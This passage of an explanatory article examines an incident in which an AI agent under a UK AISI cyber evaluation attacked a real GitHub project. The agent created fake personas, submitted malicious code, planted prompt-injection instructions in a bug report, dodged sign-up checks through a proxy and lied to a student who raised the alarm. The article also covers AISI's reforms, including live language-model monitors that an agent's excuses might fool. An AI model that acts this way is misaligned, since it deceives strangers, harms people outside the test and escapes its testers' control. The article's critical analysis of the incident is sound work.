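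AISI has not given dates for the individual notices. Sellers writes in *An American student just outed a rogue UK government AI attack* that Demir took the agent for an ordinary scammer "for most of last month" and learned the truth only weeks later. That is probably too long, because the agent ran between 25 and 28 July, and on 4 August AISI used the past tense to describe its work with GitHub to notify users. If Demir was one of those users, he thought the agent was a human hacker for ten days at most.

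The notices were useful even though the maintainer had already rejected the code. The maintainer could learn from them that the bug report and the emails came from the same attacker, and anyone who had run the agent's code would have known to check their computer. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, warned in a client alert that other organisations running agents may have no comparable way of noticing harm to outsiders and telling them about it.

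### The redacted report

On 4 August AISI published a blog post and a 35-page technical report. The report's diagram, which Willison transcribed, labels Demir PERSON_C and the agent's two accounts AGENT_GITHUB_A and AGENT_GITHUB_B, and replaces the word the agent searched for on GitHub with KEYWORD. The blog post contains no names either.

AISI seems to have disguised the wording as well as the names, since its version of Demir's warning differs from the archived one. If AISI reworded it on purpose, this was a sensible precaution, because anyone could have searched for the original sentence online and perhaps found the discussion.

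AISI was more open about its own part, and published the exact prompt it had given the agents. Schneier contrasted this with what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their incidents. Readers could check what AISI had asked the agents to do, but could not look up the argument on GitHub.

AISI kept to this policy after the names were public. In the October study, Järviniemi and colleagues still replaced the names of the developers and their projects with placeholders. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts under agreed terms, and a larger group could see a redacted version.

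### The Reuters story

Reuters identified Demir and myNetwork on 20 August, in a story by Raphael Satter and two colleagues, who checked his account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. The archived messages were useful because AISI and GitHub had been removing what the agent left behind, so the live page may no longer have shown the whole exchange.

These records are good evidence of what people wrote in public, but they can't show by themselves that miraholt31 was AISI's agent, since a human could have written the same messages. The best evidence for that is that AISI contacted Demir and told him so. The story also closely matches AISI's diagram, including the second account that vouched for the first.

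AISI referred the reporters to its report and declined further comment. Anthropic did not respond, but Country News quotes a statement on X in which the company said it was working closely with AISI and conducting its own investigation. GitHub replied by email that it had suspended the fake personas. The reporters could not reach myNetwork's creator, who made the final decision and has not publicly discussed it beyond the comments on GitHub.

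SC Media then put the two accounts together, identifying Demir as PERSON_C and adding the maintainer's username.

| | AISI, 4 August | Reuters, 20 August | SC Media, after Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demir | PERSON_C | Name and interview | Name, linked to PERSON_C |
| Project | Name withheld | myNetwork | myNetwork and myPhotos |
| Maintainer | Name withheld | "The creator" | GitHub username |
| Open internet and disabled filters | Explained | Absent | Explained |
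| Emails and prompt injection | Described | Absent | Described |
| Demir's doubts | Absent | Described | Described |

AISI's account explained how the test went wrong but did not mention that the person who raised the alarm was a student who nearly talked himself out of it. Reuters reported the student's role but not that AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access or turned off the filters. Reuters's omission is more serious because those two settings are the most relevant to AISI's responsibility.

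### Should AISI have named him?

The first argument for redaction is that neither Demir nor the two developers had consented to being part of a government experiment, and publicity could have harmed them further. Search results might have linked myNetwork with malware even though the maintainer had kept it out. Publicity could also have attracted imitators by revealing that someone had recently thought the project worth an elaborate attack.

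Naming one person also tends to expose the others involved. Once Reuters had named the project, anyone could find the maintainer's account on GitHub, and SC Media printed the username. Demir had chosen to speak to reporters but, as far as the coverage shows, the maintainer had not.

One reason to name Demir is to give him credit. He had gone to GitHub to build a record that employers would notice, and exposing this pull request was probably the most impressive thing he did there all summer. AISI could have given him some credit without naming him by writing in its blog post that a bystander had warned the maintainer.

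Naming him also gave the public a witness who did not work for AISI or an AI company. This mattered in August because Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed their own incidents only days before AISI did. According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether those incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. Demir and his emails make it hard to suspect the same of the myNetwork case.

AISI was right to withhold the names at first, since it could not decide for three strangers whether they wanted to be in the news. Demir was also entitled to identify himself. The problem is that the maintainer's privacy depended on other people's decision.

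### Two errors in later retellings

Anthropic developed Mythos 5, and AISI supplied the task, the virtual machine and the internet connection. Some summaries of the Reuters story introduced an error about who built the AI. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as "developed by a British government lab".

The entry is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The mistake may come from the opening of the Reuters story, which describes the agent as "unleashed by a British government lab". "Unleashed" could be misread as "developed", although Reuters names Anthropic's model further down.

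The other error is to say that the British government attacked the project on purpose. AISI intended the agent to hack simulated networks, and it stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. Sellers' headline, with its "rogue UK government AI attack", can give that impression, but the article explains that a frontier lab built the agent and that the agent was taking a safety test.

A commenter on Schneier's post makes a more serious version of the charge, calling the attacks "deliberate actions" because the testers knew that models without safeguards were prone to such behaviour and ran the tests anyway. This amounts to an accusation of recklessness. AISI did not want a stranger's software attacked, but it might still have taken an unreasonable risk that this would happen.

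### How much of this was AISI's fault?

The day after the disclosure, and with the benefit of hindsight, Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were entirely unsurprising once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters. Those settings alone do not reliably produce such attacks, since five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs.

But AISI had some warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it reported in a post that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In April it had described an agent that worked out from inside a sandbox which organisation was running it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. AISI therefore had good reason to ask what its agents' shortcuts might lead them to do on the open internet, even though cheating on a test is very different from lying to a stranger.

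AISI defends switching off the filters and allowing open internet access as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations". This is well supported for the filters, since Anthropic also calls switching them off standard. The evidence is weaker for open internet access, which Anthropic describes only as standard for AISI's own cyber testing at the time. In Anthropic's incidents and in the firm Irregular's tests, the models were supposed to have no internet connection. Even if most testers had allowed internet access, that would make AISI's decision more understandable, but it would not make it safe for people on GitHub.

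AISI also disagrees with OpenAI about the instructions. Out-Law quotes AISI as saying that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they could not do on the internet. Country News reports that OpenAI said both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unapproved actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. OpenAI's account makes its own model look worse, which is some reason to take it seriously. Both statements could be roughly true, because the prompt put certain systems out of bounds but gave no general rules for using the internet.

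The technical report lists five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law. The factors that Out-Law and SC Media name, including open internet access and the mix-up between the two prompts, were all AISI's decisions or mistakes.

That does not clear Anthropic, whose model attacked a stranger when most of the other models under test did not. Both organisations failed. Anthropic was responsible for how Mythos 5 behaved, and AISI was responsible for making sure that bad behaviour could not reach anyone. By October AISI had more or less adopted this standard, writing that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models "behave as expected".

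One part of AISI's August defence does not hold up well. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour "in a controlled evaluation". The evaluation was controlled in that the agent stayed inside its virtual machine. But Demir and the maintainer needed limits on whom the agent could contact, and it could write to anybody on the internet.

None of this settles whether anyone is legally liable. Out-Law, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports the case without discussing liability. Lowenstein Sandler gives mostly practical advice, telling companies to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials and contacts with outsiders. AISI could reconstruct most of this because it had kept the transcripts. Lowenstein Sandler also points out that malicious code can affect more than the party operating the agent.

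Insurance might have covered some of the damage if the attack had worked. Sellers cites Joe Toomey of the insurer Coalition, who says most cyber policies do not exclude AI-driven attacks and generally pay whether a human or a machine did the hacking. This would help a company that had installed a compromised program, but probably not the maintainer of a hobby project, who is unlikely to have a cyber policy.

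### GitHub's response

GitHub told Reuters, without giving a date, that it had suspended the fake personas under its policies on deceptive behaviour and hacking. In its summary, Lowenstein Sandler mentions a suspension as part of AISI's joint work with GitHub, so at least one would have come after the alert on 28 July.

GitHub had also suspended agents' accounts earlier. Besides the two suspensions in the myNetwork run, SC Media reports that it suspended an account that an agent had used to create several malicious repositories. An agent then appealed to get a suspended account back.

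GitHub and AISI also removed the material that the agents had left on the site. This mattered because later agents had already reused accounts and instructions left there by earlier ones, and the hidden instructions in the bug report could have misled somebody's coding assistant long after the test had ended. But outsiders lost evidence, and had to rely on AISI's redacted version or on private copies such as those Reuters saw.

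Removing the material addressed only this attack. GitHub's comment to Reuters did not mention any change to the sign-up checks that the agent had avoided by switching to a proxy.

### What AISI changed

In August AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a new approach to designing tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, which AISI published on 1 October 2026, reports that AISI had made all three changes with support from the NCSC. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber tests until then and could now resume most of its testing. It called this work the first phase and said more remained.

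The limits on internet access are the most important of the three. AISI used to allow access by default in its cyber tests but now requires a justification each time. Anthropic confirms that open access is no longer standard in those tests. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic, which will be difficult because a capable human attacker can use the whole internet. Tests with tighter limits may therefore understate what a model could do. That seems acceptable, since the risk would otherwise fall on people who have no part in the tests.

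Live monitoring should let AISI flag or block an action while the agent is attempting it. SC Media describes the plan as synchronous monitoring by a language model, meaning another AI model checks each action as the test runs. This could have caught the agent when it first planned to approach a real developer, unless the monitor accepted the agent's excuses. Network controls do not have this weakness, because they block connections regardless of how the agent justifies them.

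The third change partly corrects ordinary mistakes. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route, which should prevent another mix-up between prompts. It also wants its test designers to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to limit in advance what the model could do in that case.

AISI kept studying the problem during the pause. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because a model may notice that it is in a simulation.

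AISI gave everyone else more conventional advice, urging organisations to check outside code carefully, join the NCSC's free warning service, make cybersecurity a matter for the board, and require their suppliers to meet the government's Cyber Essentials standard. Only the first is much use to someone who maintains a small open-source project and has no board or suppliers.

OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies "in the coming weeks" to agree on safer ways to run high-risk tests. On 12 October AISI published its view of which technical practices AI developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

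Demir's demand goes further than any of this. He wants AI companies to understand the technology better before they improve it. "It can be dangerous," he told Reuters. AISI's reforms cannot meet that demand, because they limit what a badly behaved model can reach during a test but don't change the model itself. The October investigations come closer, since AISI and Anthropic were trying to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, but Anthropic had already released the model when those investigations began.

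### The audit and the METR review

In August, AISI said it was auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed. The audit is worth doing because the July incident came to light through a Tor connection, and an earlier agent that approached a stranger without using Tor might not have set off an alert. As of 17 November, AISI's blog listed no separate post on the audit.

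Anthropic's search of its own records gives an idea of the work AISI's audit involves. Anthropic first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. AISI's audit may be harder in one respect, because a public web address is not suspicious in itself where agents were allowed to use the internet. Reviewers have to judge what each agent was doing there.

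The other check is the independent review by the evaluation group METR. In August AISI said that it intended to work with METR and was still settling the scope. By 23 October AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. The list of 17 November did not include a review by METR.

The review's usefulness will depend on its scope. METR can use the transcripts to judge how the agent behaved and whether AISI and Anthropic have interpreted its reasoning fairly. To judge AISI's own conduct, METR would also need to learn who approved open internet access, what they knew about the risks, and why nobody reconsidered the decision as the models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues did not examine those questions because they limited their study to the model's alignment. AISI has not said publicly whether METR will examine them.
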